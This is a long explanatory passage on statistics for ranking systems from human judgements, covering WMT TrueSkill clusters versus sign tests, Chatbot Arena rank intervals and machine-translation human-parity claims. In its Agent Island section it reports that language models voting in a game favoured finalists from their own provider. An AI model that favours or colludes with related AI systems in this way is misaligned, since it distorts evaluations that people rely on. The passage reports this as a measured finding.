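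WMT officially treated systems in the same cluster as tied, which can be misleading because a chain of overlapping rank ranges can link systems whose own ranges don't overlap. Koehn applied the method to WMT's 2012 French-to-English contest, which had 15 systems and about 13,000 judgements. Only the last system separated from the rest. The other 14 formed one cluster, which included LIMSI, with a range of 1–3, and JHU, with a range of 12–14. The judgements clearly separated those two, but the overlapping ranges of the systems between them put both in the same cluster.

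The clusters also depend on how many judgements the organiser collected. Koehn estimated that 30,000 judgements would have divided the same 15 systems into about four clusters, with each system's range covering about three ranks.

### What the 5% level means here

WMT reported its clusters at the 5% level, which here means that the organiser discards 5% of each system's resampled ranks. Resampling estimates how much a system's rank would change if the organiser had collected different judgements from the same source. Unlike a sign test, it does not assume that two systems are equally good.

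The procedure does not guarantee that at most 5% of the published ranges are wrong, so Koehn checked this by simulation. He gave 15 imaginary systems known qualities, generated five-way rankings from them, and counted how often a system's true rank fell outside its range. He also built ranges from sign tests on every pair of systems. For example, a system that is significantly worse than 2 others, significantly better than 9 and not distinguishable from 3 has a range of 3–6.

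| Judgements | Average range from sign tests | True rank outside it | Clusters | Average range from resampling | True rank outside it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 ranks | 0.8% | 1.0 | 4.6 ranks | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 5.4 ranks | 0.7% | 1.4 | 3.3 ranks | 2.3% | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 ranks | 0.9% | 2.0 | 2.9 ranks | 2.1% | 5.3 |

Resampling gave narrower ranges and two to three times as many clusters in most of the simulations. It made more mistakes, but the error rate stayed below 5%, even though the ten judgements from each simulated ranking were not independent. The rate probably stayed low partly because ranks are whole numbers, so a range often covers more than 95% of the runs. The simulation was still a favourable case, because it had no ties and no differences between judges, spread the systems' qualities evenly, and ranked them by Expected Wins instead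 of TrueSkill.

A p-value for A against B depends only on the judgements between A and B, but a cluster boundary also depends on which other systems take part. In the four-system example, A finished ahead of B in 979 runs and ahead of C in 981. Each lead is large enough to separate the pair if no other system is close. But at least one of B and C finished ahead of A in 37 runs, which was enough to extend A's range to second place.

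Suppose we remove C and the other three systems keep their order in every run. A now comes first in 979 runs, and discarding its worst 25 ranks removes all 21 of its second places. The three rank ranges become 1, 2 and 3, so each system has its own cluster. A now counts as better than B, although no judge has changed a verdict about either system.

The number of clusters also depends on the confidence level. At the 5% level, WMT's 2014 English-to-German ranking had a cluster of nine systems. The organisers attributed this to a shortage of judgements, since that contest had 18 systems, and published clusters at the 10% level for that language pair only. Its cluster count is therefore not directly comparable with those of the other language pairs.

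Each range also applies to one system at a time. If 13 systems each have a 95% range, the chance that all 13 ranges are right can be well below 95%. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a separate method to cover all the ranks at once. They calculate intervals for the gaps between every pair of systems and widen them until there is 95% confidence that all of them are right. They then count how many systems are clearly better and clearly worse than each one, as Koehn did with sign tests. Their intervals account for the covariance that TrueSkill drops.

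They applied the one-system version to Chatbot Arena votes on ten language models, taken from a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, and let each model's strength vary with the type of question. For questions tagged as specific, Grok-4's range included only first place. For questions that called for technical accuracy, its estimated rank was sixth and its range was first to tenth.

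## Where ratings and tests agree and where they differ

WMT published cluster rankings and sign tests for the same judgements, so the two can be compared for each pair of systems. The 2014 and 2016 reports by Bojar and colleagues both list the TrueSkill clusters and add a table of head-to-head results for each language pair. Each cell gives the share of untied judgements that one system won against another, with a mark if a sign test found the difference significant. The counts below use the 5% level with no correction for the number of tests.

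| Contest | Judgements per pair | Pairs in different clusters | Of these, not significant | Pairs in the same cluster | Of these, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2014 | 324 | 70 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| English to Czech, 2014 | 1,242 | 38 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| German to English, 2016 | 465 | 30 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

The two methods gave the same answer for 141 of the 168 pairs, or 84%. They agreed most often in the English-to-Czech contest, which had by far the most judgements per pair. In the 2014 German-to-English contest, which had the fewest, clusters separated many pairs that the sign test could not. In the 2016 contest, the mismatches were mostly pairs that the sign test separated and the clusters did not.

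### Pairs that only the clusters separate

Fourteen of the 17 mismatched pairs of German-to-English systems in 2014 were in neighbouring clusters. In 14 of the 17, the higher-ranked system also won more of the direct judgements, but by too little for a test on about 324 judgements to detect. In the other three, the lower-ranked system won more.

One of those three pairs shows how indirect evidence can outweigh direct evidence. The system RWTH finished one cluster above DCU-ICTCAS. In direct comparisons, judges preferred DCU-ICTCAS 54% of the time, which was not significant. But RWTH did better than DCU-ICTCAS against nine of the 11 other systems, and its average win rate against all 11 was 48%, compared with 44% for DCU-ICTCAS. Each of the two had about ten times as many judgements against those 11 systems as against the other, so TrueSkill put RWTH ahead.

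TrueSkill's answer is the better guess if a single number can describe each system's quality. There is less reason to trust it if the question is only which of these two translations people prefer, because the direct judgements slightly favour the one TrueSkill ranks lower.

Correcting the sign tests for the number of pairs makes the mismatch larger. With 78 tests, Bonferroni's correction requires a system to win about 60% of 324 untied judgements for a significant difference. If every pair had the average number of judgements, at least 29 of the 70 pairs in different clusters would not differ significantly, compared with 17 before the correction.

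Some of the cluster boundaries are probably less certain than they appear. WMT resampled judgements one at a time, but judgements from the same five-way ranking are not independent, so the rank ranges are too narrow. One doubtful case is at the bottom of the 2016 German-to-English table, where JHU-SYNTAX, from Johns Hopkins University, and ONLINE-F, an anonymised online service, are in separate clusters although each won 50% of the direct judgements between them. Against the other eight systems, JHU-SYNTAX won 30% on average and ONLINE-F won 28%. That gap is about two standard errors if the judgements were independent, and less if they were not.

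The TrueSkill scores of JHU-SYNTAX (−0.67) and ONLINE-F (−0.93) are also further apart than their win rates imply. Under WMT's settings, a score is nearly proportional to wins minus losses. If both systems had had the same number of untied judgements, ONLINE-F's score would have been about a tenth further below zero than JHU-SYNTAX's, but it was more than a third further below. ONLINE-F probably had more untied judgements, and each extra judgement tends to lower the score of a system that usually loses, even if its quality is the same.

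### Pairs that only the sign test separates

In the 2016 German-to-English contest, six systems shared the second cluster, but the sign test found significant differences in five of their 15 pairs. The definition of a cluster explains two of these five disagreements. ONLINE-B won 57% of its judgements against JHU-PBMT, and their rank ranges, 2–5 and 6–7, do not overlap. They were placed in one cluster because UEDIN-PBMT's range, 5–7, overlapped both. The same happened with ONLINE-A and JHU-PBMT. In both cases the rank ranges agree with the sign test, but the clusters do not show the difference.

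In the other three pairs, UEDIN-PBMT lost to a system whose range overlapped its own. These differences may be false alarms, because the contest had 45 pairs and the sign tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons. With Bonferroni's correction, a system would need to win nearly 58% of 465 untied judgements for the difference to be significant. No winner in the five significant pairs reached that share.

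The English-to-Czech disagreement is harder to dismiss. CU-DEPFIX and CU-BOJAR, both from Charles University in Prague, were in the top cluster, but CU-DEPFIX won 58% of their direct judgements. That difference would remain significant after correcting for 45 tests if at least a little over a third of the pair's roughly 1,240 judgements were not ties. Against the other eight systems, however, their average win rates were almost the same, at 60.6% and 60.1%.

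Ties could explain how both results can hold. If two systems often produce nearly the same translation, most judgements between them are ties. The sign test drops those ties, but in a TrueSkill ranking, chance variation in thousands of judgements against other opponents can obscure the few direct wins.

In the earlier example of 1,000 judgements between A and B, with 900 ties, 62 wins for A and 38 for B, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.02. Suppose each system also has 8,000 independent, untied judgements against eight other systems and wins 4,800 of them. The direct judgements put A's wins minus losses 48 ahead of B's, but that difference varies with a standard deviation of about 124 when the other judgements are resampled. With WMT's settings, A would finish ahead in only about 65% of the resampled rankings, so the two systems' rank ranges would overlap.

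With no ties and the same 62% share, A would have 620 direct wins and 380 losses. Its lead would be 480 instead of 48, and it would finish ahead in more than 99.9% of the resampled rankings. So when ties are frequent, two systems can differ significantly in a sign test but be indistinguishable in a ranking. The sign test then measures which system judges prefer when they have a preference, while the ranking measures how much the difference matters in the contest as a whole.

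### Generative Agents: ratings and tests on 100 rankings

In WMT's contests, different judges saw different sets of systems. In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), every judge ranked the same five conditions, so uneven comparisons can't explain any mismatch between ratings and tests. A language model generated the behaviour of 25 characters in a simulated town. The software stored each character's experiences as text, drew general conclusions from them (reflection) and made plans.

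To learn which of these parts mattered, the researchers interviewed the characters running on the full software and on three reduced versions. Crowdworkers also wrote answers in the characters' voices. One hundred people then each watched a replay of a character's life and ranked the five sets of answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings.

| Condition | μ | σ |
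|---|---|---|
| Full software | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Answers by crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 |

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" tested for significance using the raw ranks rather than the TrueSkill ratings. It first used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the average ranks of several groups differ more than chance would explain. The test statistic was 150.29. If the five conditions were equal, it would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Dunn's test then compared the average ranks two at a time, with p-values adjusted by Holm's method. Nine of the ten pairs differed with p < 0.001. The exception was the two lowest-ranked conditions, the crowdworkers and the version with no memory, reflection or planning.

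TrueSkill's ratings give only slightly stronger evidence of a difference between that pair. The gap of 1.74 implies a 96% chance that the crowdworkers are better, just short of the 97.5% that corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The ratings and the tests disagree about another pair. The two versions without reflection, one with planning and one without, are only 1.24 points apart, which gives the one with planning a 90% chance of being better. Yet Dunn's test found a significant difference between them, and none between the crowdworkers and the weakest version, which are further apart on the TrueSkill scale. Dunn's test uses the same standard error for every pair in this design, so the gap in average rank must have been larger for the first pair than for the second. This may be because TrueSkill ratings depend on the order in which the judgements are processed. Park and colleagues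 do not describe averaging the ratings over several orders, and with the usual drift setting the last participants processed would have counted most.

Kruskal-Wallis and Dunn's test assume that different people rated each condition, but here each person ranked all five. When a person moves one condition up, another has to move down, so differences between conditions vary more than the tests assume, and Dunn's standard errors are about 10% too small. The Friedman test is designed for complete rankings. If nobody gave ties, it would produce a statistic of about 120 from the same average ranks, so the overall result would still be highly significant.

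### An effect size based on certainty

Park and colleagues also used the ratings to calculate an effect size, Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, so it shows how large a difference is compared with the variation between people. They used TrueSkill's σ as the standard deviation and reported *d* = 8.16 between the full software and the weakest version, which they described as eight standard deviations.

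For that pair, the published ratings give a gap of 8.68 and a typical σ of 0.71, so the result should be 12.2, not 8.16. The value 8.16 matches the gap, divided by σ, between the version with no reflection and the weakest version, which suggests that the calculation used the wrong row.

The choice of σ is a more serious problem than the wrong row. TrueSkill's σ measures uncertainty about a condition's rating, so it falls as more people take part. With no drift, four times as many participants would roughly halve σ and double *d*, even if opinions were divided in the same way. An effect size should instead settle on a fixed value as data accumulate.

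In TrueSkill, the performance noise β describes how much verdicts vary. On the usual scale β is 4.17, so the gap of 8.68 between the full software and the weakest version is about 2.1 standard deviations of that noise. The model then predicts that people would prefer the full software's answers about 93% of the time. This is a large effect, and the percentage is easier to interpret than a *d* of 8 or 12.

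*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports the probability that one language model is better than another separately from the share of games it is expected to win. The models played 999 games in which they talked, formed alliances and voted each other out. Murphy rated them with a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to games with more than two players. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 99.8% probability of being better than GPT-5.2, but was expected to win only 64% of games between the two. GPT-5.2 had a 66% probability of being better than GPT-5.3-codex, and was expected to win 52% of their games.

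Murphy expresses the certainty as Cliff's delta, the probability that the first model is better minus the probability that it is worse. For GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.2, the value is 0.996. Murphy labels it as confidence in the order, but researchers often use Cliff's delta as an effect size, so a reader could mistake 0.996 for a large lead.

### Preferences that form a circle

Preferences are intransitive when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither TrueSkill nor Bradley-Terry can represent this, because A's skill would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. Pairwise significance tests can show such a cycle, because each test compares only two systems.

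A cycle can arise even when nobody's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose three language models answer equal numbers of questions about coding, mathematics and creative writing, and that judges always agree on the best answer:

| Type of question | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Mathematics | B | C | A |
| Creative writing | C | A | B |

If each pair gets 300 judgements, 100 on each type of question, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 200 to 100. A sign test on each pair gives a p-value of about one in a hundred million. But every model has 300 wins and 300 losses, so TrueSkill, averaged over many orders of the judgements, gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair. An organiser who relied on the ratings would miss all three differences.

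Collecting more judgements would not fix this, but rating the models separately for each type of question would, since there is no cycle within a type.

Apparent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common by chance. If three systems are equally good and there are no ties, each of the three contests between them is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle, so a quarter of such groups would appear to have one. Convincing evidence of a cycle requires a significant result for all three pairs, with a correction for the number of groups the researcher searched.

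In WMT's 2014 German-to-English table, the 13 systems make 286 groups of three, and five of these groups form cycles. In one, judges preferred ONLINE-A to EU-BRIDGE in 56% of untied judgements, EU-BRIDGE to UEDIN-PHRASE in 55% and UEDIN-PHRASE to ONLINE-A in 51%. Only the first of these is significant, and none of the five cycles has three significant results. If all 13 systems had been equal, about 71 groups would have formed cycles.

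The prediction test that led WMT to adopt TrueSkill gives a rough limit on how much cycles could matter. Bojar and colleagues compared each ranking method with a benchmark that can follow cycles because it predicts the most common verdict for each pair separately. For German to English in 2014, the benchmark was right 45.2% of the time and TrueSkill 43.7%. The widest gap was for Russian to English, where they scored 50.6% and 47.7%. Cycles can explain at most these gaps, and chance probably explains part of them.

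Rankings of language models may be more prone to the problem, because the questions vary more and the opponents can affect the result. In *Agent Island*, the eliminated players choose the winner from two finalists. Murphy found that a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from its own provider, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and a non-significant 3.7 points for Anthropic's.

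A finalist's chance of winning therefore depends partly on which models are voting. Murphy acknowledges that this calls the scoring model into question, since that model assumes that a player's skill does not depend on the others in the game. Voting of this kind could also produce a cycle. For example, A could beat B when A's provider has more voters, but lose to a weaker C when C's provider has more.

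### Rankings that leave some pairs undecided

Separate ratings for each type of question avoid cycles that come from pooling, but they leave fewer judgements for each rating. Several methods from 2026 address this shortage and show which parts of a ranking cannot be determined from the data.

In one example, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 votes on five models and let each model's strength change linearly with question length. Two models swap places where their lines cross. The 95% intervals for the ranks were narrow for short questions and wider for long ones. Beyond a certain length, the data did not support any order among several models. The method then gives a partial order, which ranks only the pairs that the data separate.

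A partial order loses less information than WMT's clusters. In the 2016 German-to-English contest, it could have ranked ONLINE-B above JHU-PBMT while leaving UEDIN-PBMT undecided against both. With clusters, all three had to be tied.

In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) get more from few judgements by sharing evidence between question types. They put the models' strengths in a table, with a row for each question type and a column for each model, and assume that the table has low rank. This means that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, account for a model's strengths on all the question types.

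For example, rating 30 models separately on ten types of question takes 290 numbers, because only differences between models count within each type. If two underlying abilities explain all the strengths, 74 numbers are enough. Votes on mathematics questions can then help estimate strengths in coding, as long as the two types draw on the same abilities.

To calculate how uncertain the gaps between the models are, Li and colleagues estimate how much each vote influenced each gap. They repeatedly multiply those influences by random numbers to simulate how the errors in all the gaps vary together. They then turn intervals for the gaps into possible ranks, much as Avelar Menendez and colleagues do.

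The result can also answer narrower questions, such as whether a model is among the top three of 30. The answer is yes if the intervals put at least 27 models below it, and no if they put at least three above it. Otherwise the method leaves the question undecided. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes, the method found the top models more accurately than separate Bradley-Terry fits when votes were scarce, and it left fewer questions undecided.

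TrueSkill has no equivalent of these guarantees, since its σ values and WMT's rank ranges each cover one system at a time.

The newer guarantees depend on assumptions too. Li and colleagues assume that votes follow a Bradley-Terry model within each type of question, which rules out cycles within a type. They also assume that pairs come from a fixed random scheme in which every pair gets a reasonable share of the votes. Using earlier results to choose the next pair, as TrueSkill allows, would break that second assumption.

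*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses earlier results to choose which pairs to test. It tests one pair at a time, limits the chance of naming the wrong winner, and passes the winners to a sorting algorithm. It saves judgements by skipping pairs whose order seems to follow from earlier results, and in the paper's experiments it needed only about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget to rank the models. The ranking is complete instead of partial, but if preferences form a cycle, the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm tested.

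## Deciding whether a system equals humans

Some evaluations try to show that a machine is as good as a person, a claim researchers call human parity. This is harder to support than the claim that one system beats another, because significance tests and TrueSkill clusters are used to detect differences, and failing to detect one is weak evidence of equality.

### The 2018 claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators. They gave two definitions of parity. A machine reaches parity under the first if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human's, and under the second if people's scores for machine and human translations show no statistically significant difference. They chose the second because researchers can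 test it, and added that parity on one test set may not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

Bilingual crowd workers scored nine sets of translations from 0 to 100 against the Chinese source. Hassan and colleagues then used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to group the sets into clusters and treated sets in the same cluster as tied.

| Cluster | Translation | Average standardised score |
|---|---|---|
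| 1 | Microsoft's best research system | 0.237 |
| 1 | New human translation, commissioned for the study | 0.220 |
| 2 | Google Translate output corrected by people | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | −0.094 |
| 3 | WMT's own human reference translation | −0.115 |

Sogou had also reached parity by the second definition, since it tied with WMT's human reference translation. Hassan and colleagues had commissioned a new translation because they knew that WMT's reference contained errors.

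A more basic flaw is that the definition also counts it as parity when a test finds no significant difference, which may happen only because there is too little data. The table shows how often a sign test would find "parity" when judges actually prefer the human translation.

| Untied judgements | Judges prefer the human 55% of the time | Judges prefer the human 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 76% |
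| 200 | 74% | 21% |
| 400 | 52% | 2% |

With five judgements the test can never find a difference, so the system is always declared equal to humans. A developer who wants to claim parity is therefore more likely to succeed with a small study, or with careless judges, whose random verdicts pull the result towards an even split.

In the Microsoft study, for example, workers scored one sample of sentences in three rounds, giving at least 609 scores per set of translations in each. The Microsoft systems scored significantly higher than the corrected Google output in the first round. They did not in the second and third, so by the study's definition they were only at parity with it. When Hassan and colleagues pooled the three rounds, the difference was significant again.

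### Three translations ranked with TrueSkill

Toral and colleagues doubted the result for other reasons. The crowd workers were not translators, and they saw sentences in random order, without the surrounding text. Only 1,001 of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set were originally Chinese. WMT had produced the rest by translating English news into Chinese. Translated text, or translationese, tends to be simpler than original writing and so easier for a machine to translate. In equal amounts of text, the originally Chinese part had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated part.

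For their own evaluation, they used three English translations from the Microsoft study: the new human translation and the outputs of Microsoft's system and Google Translate. They shuffled the 169 documents in the test set and took the first 49. Of these, 41 (299 sentences) were originally Chinese and 8 (204 sentences) were originally English.

For each sentence, five people ranked the three translations, with ties allowed, and saw the Chinese sentences before and after it. Two were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language processing, one of whom ranked only the first 18 documents. Each ranking gives three pairwise judgements, for a total of 6,675. Toral and colleagues then followed WMT's procedure, running TrueSkill 1,000 times and forming clusters at the 5% level.

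| Judgements used | Number | Human | Microsoft | Google | Human and Microsoft in separate clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,675 | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 | Yes, human ahead |
| Originally Chinese text | 3,873 | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Yes, human ahead |
| Originally English text | 2,802 | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | No |
| Originally Chinese text, professional judges | 1,785 | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 | Yes, human ahead |
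| Originally Chinese text, non-expert judges | 2,088 | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 | No |

The human translation scored clearly higher than Microsoft's system on text originally written in Chinese. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher, but not by enough to separate the two. This second result is weak evidence because it comes from only eight documents. The human translators also worked from poor Chinese. Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors or mistranslated names in most of the Chinese sentences. In one case the human translation left out the word "loft", and both professional judges ranked it below Microsoft's version.

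The professionals separated the human translation from Microsoft's but the non-experts did not, so an evaluation with only the non-experts would have found parity. The non-experts made more judgements, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference. Their ratings were also almost as certain, with confidence intervals for the three translations that had a combined width of 3.076, compared with 3.066 for the professionals. But the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was only 0.38 points in the non-experts' ratings, compared with 1.05 in the professionals'. Toral and colleagues suggest that non-experts overlook finer errors and so are more lenient towards machines.

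In this study, every judge ranked all three translations of each sentence, so TrueSkill could not save work by choosing which pairs to compare. The 3,873 judgements on Chinese text give about 1,291 for each pair of translations. A sign test on the judgements comparing the human translation with Microsoft's would have given a p-value that did not depend on how either did against Google. The published scores don't show how often judges preferred the human translation, although Toral and colleagues released the judgements.

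Toral and colleagues also treat the judgements as independent in their clusters, although the judgements come from five people and 41 documents, and the professional result is based on two people. They acknowledge that they had only five judges and one language pair.

### The same answer from Microsoft's own scores

They then reanalysed the crowd workers' scores from the Microsoft study with a mixed-effects regression for scores that lie between fixed limits. The model had random effects for the sentence and the worker, and fixed effects for the sentence's length, its original language and the source of the translation.

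For originally Chinese sentences, the human translation scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than Microsoft's (p = 0.06). For originally English sentences, Microsoft's was slightly ahead (p = 0.3). Translationese raised Microsoft's score by more than 6 points and Google's by more than 10, but hardly changed the human translation's. Fitting the model to the originally Chinese sentences alone made the human lead significant at the 5% level.

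This agreement shows that the human lead did not come from TrueSkill or from ranking, since different judges, using a different way of judging and a different statistical method, also found it. The regression adds some reassurance because it allowed for differences between judges and sentences, which the TrueSkill clusters ignored. But its evidence is modest, because the two p-values come from overlapping data and the result moved from just above 0.05 to below it when the researchers changed the model.

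Graham and colleagues later split the same scores by the sentences' original language, without a regression. On the 92 originally Chinese sentences, the human translation averaged 0.185 and Microsoft's best system 0.042. On the 89 originally English ones, the human translation averaged 0.252 and Microsoft's system 0.434. The two differences nearly cancelled in the pooled scores, so the original study found a tie.

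### Single sentences and whole documents

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested Microsoft's claim of human parity with sign tests instead of TrueSkill. They used only news originally written in Chinese and hired professional translators, averaging 13.7 years of experience, as judges. The judges chose between the human translation and Microsoft's, seeing either isolated sentences or whole articles. Some judged adequacy, meaning how well the English expressed the Chinese. Others judged fluency without seeing the Chinese.

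| Question | Text shown | Untied judgements for the human | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 86 of 189 | 46% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Documents | 104 of 178 | 58% | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentences | 106 of 172 | 62% | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Documents | 99 of 143 | 69% | below 0.001 |

When judging single sentences, the professionals had no significant preference for either translation's adequacy, which matches Microsoft's finding, but they preferred the human translation when judging whole documents. Context probably made the difference, because the two shares differ by 13 points, about 2.5 standard errors if the judgements were independent. One result being significant and the other not would not be enough to prove this.

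A judge who sees only one sentence of a translated article may have no way to know that a name in it is wrong. In an article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translated the name in three ways, including "Twitter Move Car". In another article, the machine turned a cultural festival into the "2016 Python Cultural Festival".

The study had weaknesses too. The adequacy result for sentences comes from only two judges, because the researchers excluded two others who had seen some of the same text in the documents. The researchers also assumed that human translation was still better, and looked for a way of judging that would show it.

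### Which human, and which judge

A machine can be at parity with one professional translator and not with another. In their 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the Chinese articles from another agency, which also had a native English speaker revise it. Professional judges preferred the first translation for adequacy in 64% of documents and the second in 27%. By Microsoft's definition, the second translation failed to reach human parity, although a professional had produced it.

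One of the researchers, who is bilingual, then checked the translations of 150 sentences without knowing where each one came from. The researcher found at least one error in 81 of the first human translator's sentences, 103 of the second's and 118 of the machine's. The machine did significantly worse than the first translator, but not significantly worse than the second.

Läubli and colleagues also reported that judges had no significant preference between the machine and the second translation for adequacy. The published percentages are consistent with this for documents but not for sentences. For sentences, they imply that judges preferred the human translation in about 194 judgements and the machine translation in about 144, and a sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.008.

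Toral (2020) re-examined the WMT 2019 results in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. The official results had ranked a Facebook system equal to the human translation from English to Russian and above it from English to German, and several systems equal to it from German to English. Toral had people rank the human translation against Facebook's on the first 20 documents of each test set, with access to the whole source document.

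Toral used sign tests for three language pairs, two of which involved only two translations. With only two, TrueSkill has no choice of which translations to compare and no indirect evidence to use, but its result can still depend on the order of the judgements.

| Languages | Judges | Untied judgements for the human | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Translators | 222 of 432 | 51% | 0.6 |
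| English to German | Non-translators | 332 of 715 | 46% | 0.06 |
| English to Russian | Translators | 499 of 905 | 55% | below 0.01 |
| English to Russian | Non-translators | 275 of 491 | 56% | below 0.01 |
| German to English, first human translation | Translators | 325 of 544 | 60% | below 0.001 |
| German to English, first human translation | Non-translator | 59 of 268 | 22% | below 0.001 |
| German to English, second human translation | Translators | 255 of 529 | 48% | 0.4 |
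| German to English, second human translation | Non-translator | 69 of 255 | 27% | below 0.001 |

For German-to-English translation, the result depended on the judge and on which human translation the machine was compared with. The two judges who were translators preferred one human translation to the machine's and were undecided about the other. The only judge who was not a translator strongly preferred the machine's translation to both.

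WMT's judges scored the German-to-English translations by comparing them with a reference, the second human translation in the table. The machine's wording was closer to that reference than the first human translation's was. Toral therefore suspects that the judges marked the first translation down for its different wording, although the translators in the new study thought it was the better of the two.

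He leaves open which human a machine should have to match. A chess program can be tested against the world champion, but there is no agreed way to identify the best translator. He also asks whether professionals should be the judges, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. There is further evidence against relying on crowd workers to notice errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which released annotations of more than 100,000 translated segments from WMT 2020, found that some automatic metrics were more accurate than crowd workers.

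### Testing for equality

Toral concluded that the English-to-German system had reached parity under Microsoft's definition. The translators preferred the human translation in 222 of 432 untied judgements, or 51.4%. The 95% interval for the true share is about 47% to 56%, so the data are consistent with either a slight preference for the machine or a clear preference for the human translation.

An equivalence test is the right tool here. It starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the researcher claims equality only after rejecting it. With a margin of 5 points, for example, the two translations count as equal if the human's true share lies between 45% and 55%. The researcher checks this with two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

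- If the true share were 45%, the probability of 222 or more preferences for the human would be about 0.004.
- If it were 55%, the probability of 222 or fewer would be about 0.07.

Both p-values have to be below 0.05, so the test narrowly fails. It would have passed with 220 preferences for the human. The test is equivalent to checking whether the 90% interval, here 47.4% to 55.3%, lies inside the margin. A 90% interval keeps the risk of wrongly claiming equality at 5% because the true share can be beyond only one end of the margin at a time.

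A small study no longer makes it easier to claim parity. If the two translations were exactly equal, a study with 432 judgements would pass this test only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of passing requires about 860 untied judgements, slightly more than the 783 needed to detect a 55% preference. With a margin of 2 points, it requires about 5,400.

Ties need more care here than in a test for a difference. Toral's two translators called 170 of their 602 judgements ties, and the test above ignores them, although a tie is direct evidence that two translations are close. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the human's share is 51.0% with a 90% interval of 48.2% to 53.8%, which passes the test for equality within 5 points. But counting ties this way makes the test more lenient. With so many ties, an overall share of 55% means that judges who have a preference choose the human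 about 57% of the time. The researcher should therefore decide how to treat ties when setting the margin.

Both calculations also treat the judgements as independent, but the two translators judged the same sentences, and one chose the human translation in 54.7% of untied judgements while the other did so in 48.5%. Accounting for this dependence would widen the interval, and two translators are too few to show how much translators differ in general.

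### Equality from TrueSkill ratings

Systems that share a TrueSkill cluster may still differ in quality, because fewer judgements tend to produce larger clusters. In Koehn's WMT 2012 example, 14 systems shared a cluster. If one of them had been a human translator, treating the cluster as a tie would have meant that the other 13 had all reached human parity.

Testing for equality with the ratings themselves would take a Bayesian version of the equivalence test. A bell curve gives no probability to a gap of exactly zero, so the claim has to be that the gap lies within a margin, with a stated probability such as 95%. For Toral's English-to-German result, if every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely before seeing the judgements, the probability that the human's true share is between 45% and 55% is about 93%, so this test also narrowly fails.

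TrueSkill's usual settings make it impossible to claim that a system equals humans to within a 55% share of wins. On the Xbox scale, that share corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 points. The usual drift keeps σ at about 0.8, so even if two systems have exactly the same μ, the probability that the gap between them is within 0.74 points is only 49%.

The TrueSkill settings that Sakaguchi and colleagues published for translation favour equality too strongly. For 3,873 judgements, the number on originally Chinese text in the 2018 study by Toral and colleagues, the published formula sets the performance noise β to about 24. Before anyone has judged a sentence, the model then gives a probability of nearly 1 that any two systems are within 5 percentage points of an even split. A Bayesian claim of equality needs a starting belief that leaves real differences possible, and a β that makes the predicted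 shares match the observed ones. The calculation should also keep the covariance between the two skills, which TrueSkill drops.

### Were the studies too small?

Graham and colleagues objected that neither Toral and colleagues nor Läubli and colleagues had discussed statistical power in their 2018 studies. They were most critical of the document-level experiment, which they said used as few as 55 documents, compared with about 1,500 segments in a typical WMT evaluation.

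The power calculations in their paper show that this criticism is right about studies that find a tie. But the main finding of both 2018 studies was a difference, and low power cannot explain why judges preferred the human translation. It does mean that the 58% preference on documents may be exaggerated.

The 2018 paper's count of 55 is also too low. The 2020 article by Läubli and colleagues describes two separate sets of 50 documents, each judged by two people, which makes 100 documents and 200 judgements. Each judge was given 5 additional nonsense items to catch careless answers.

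The objection applies better to the finding that judges had no preference on single sentences. But judges preferred the human in 86 of those 189 judgements, which puts the 95% interval for the true share at about 38% to 53%. That excludes a preference for the human as strong as the one on documents.

Graham and colleagues say that TrueSkill aims to minimise the number of judgements when resources are limited, so its results may not be directly comparable with those of standard significance tests. That is its aim, but Toral and colleagues did not use that feature. They collected every comparison and then resampled the results. Graham and colleagues are still right that the results may not be directly comparable, because a cluster also depends on the other systems in the ranking.

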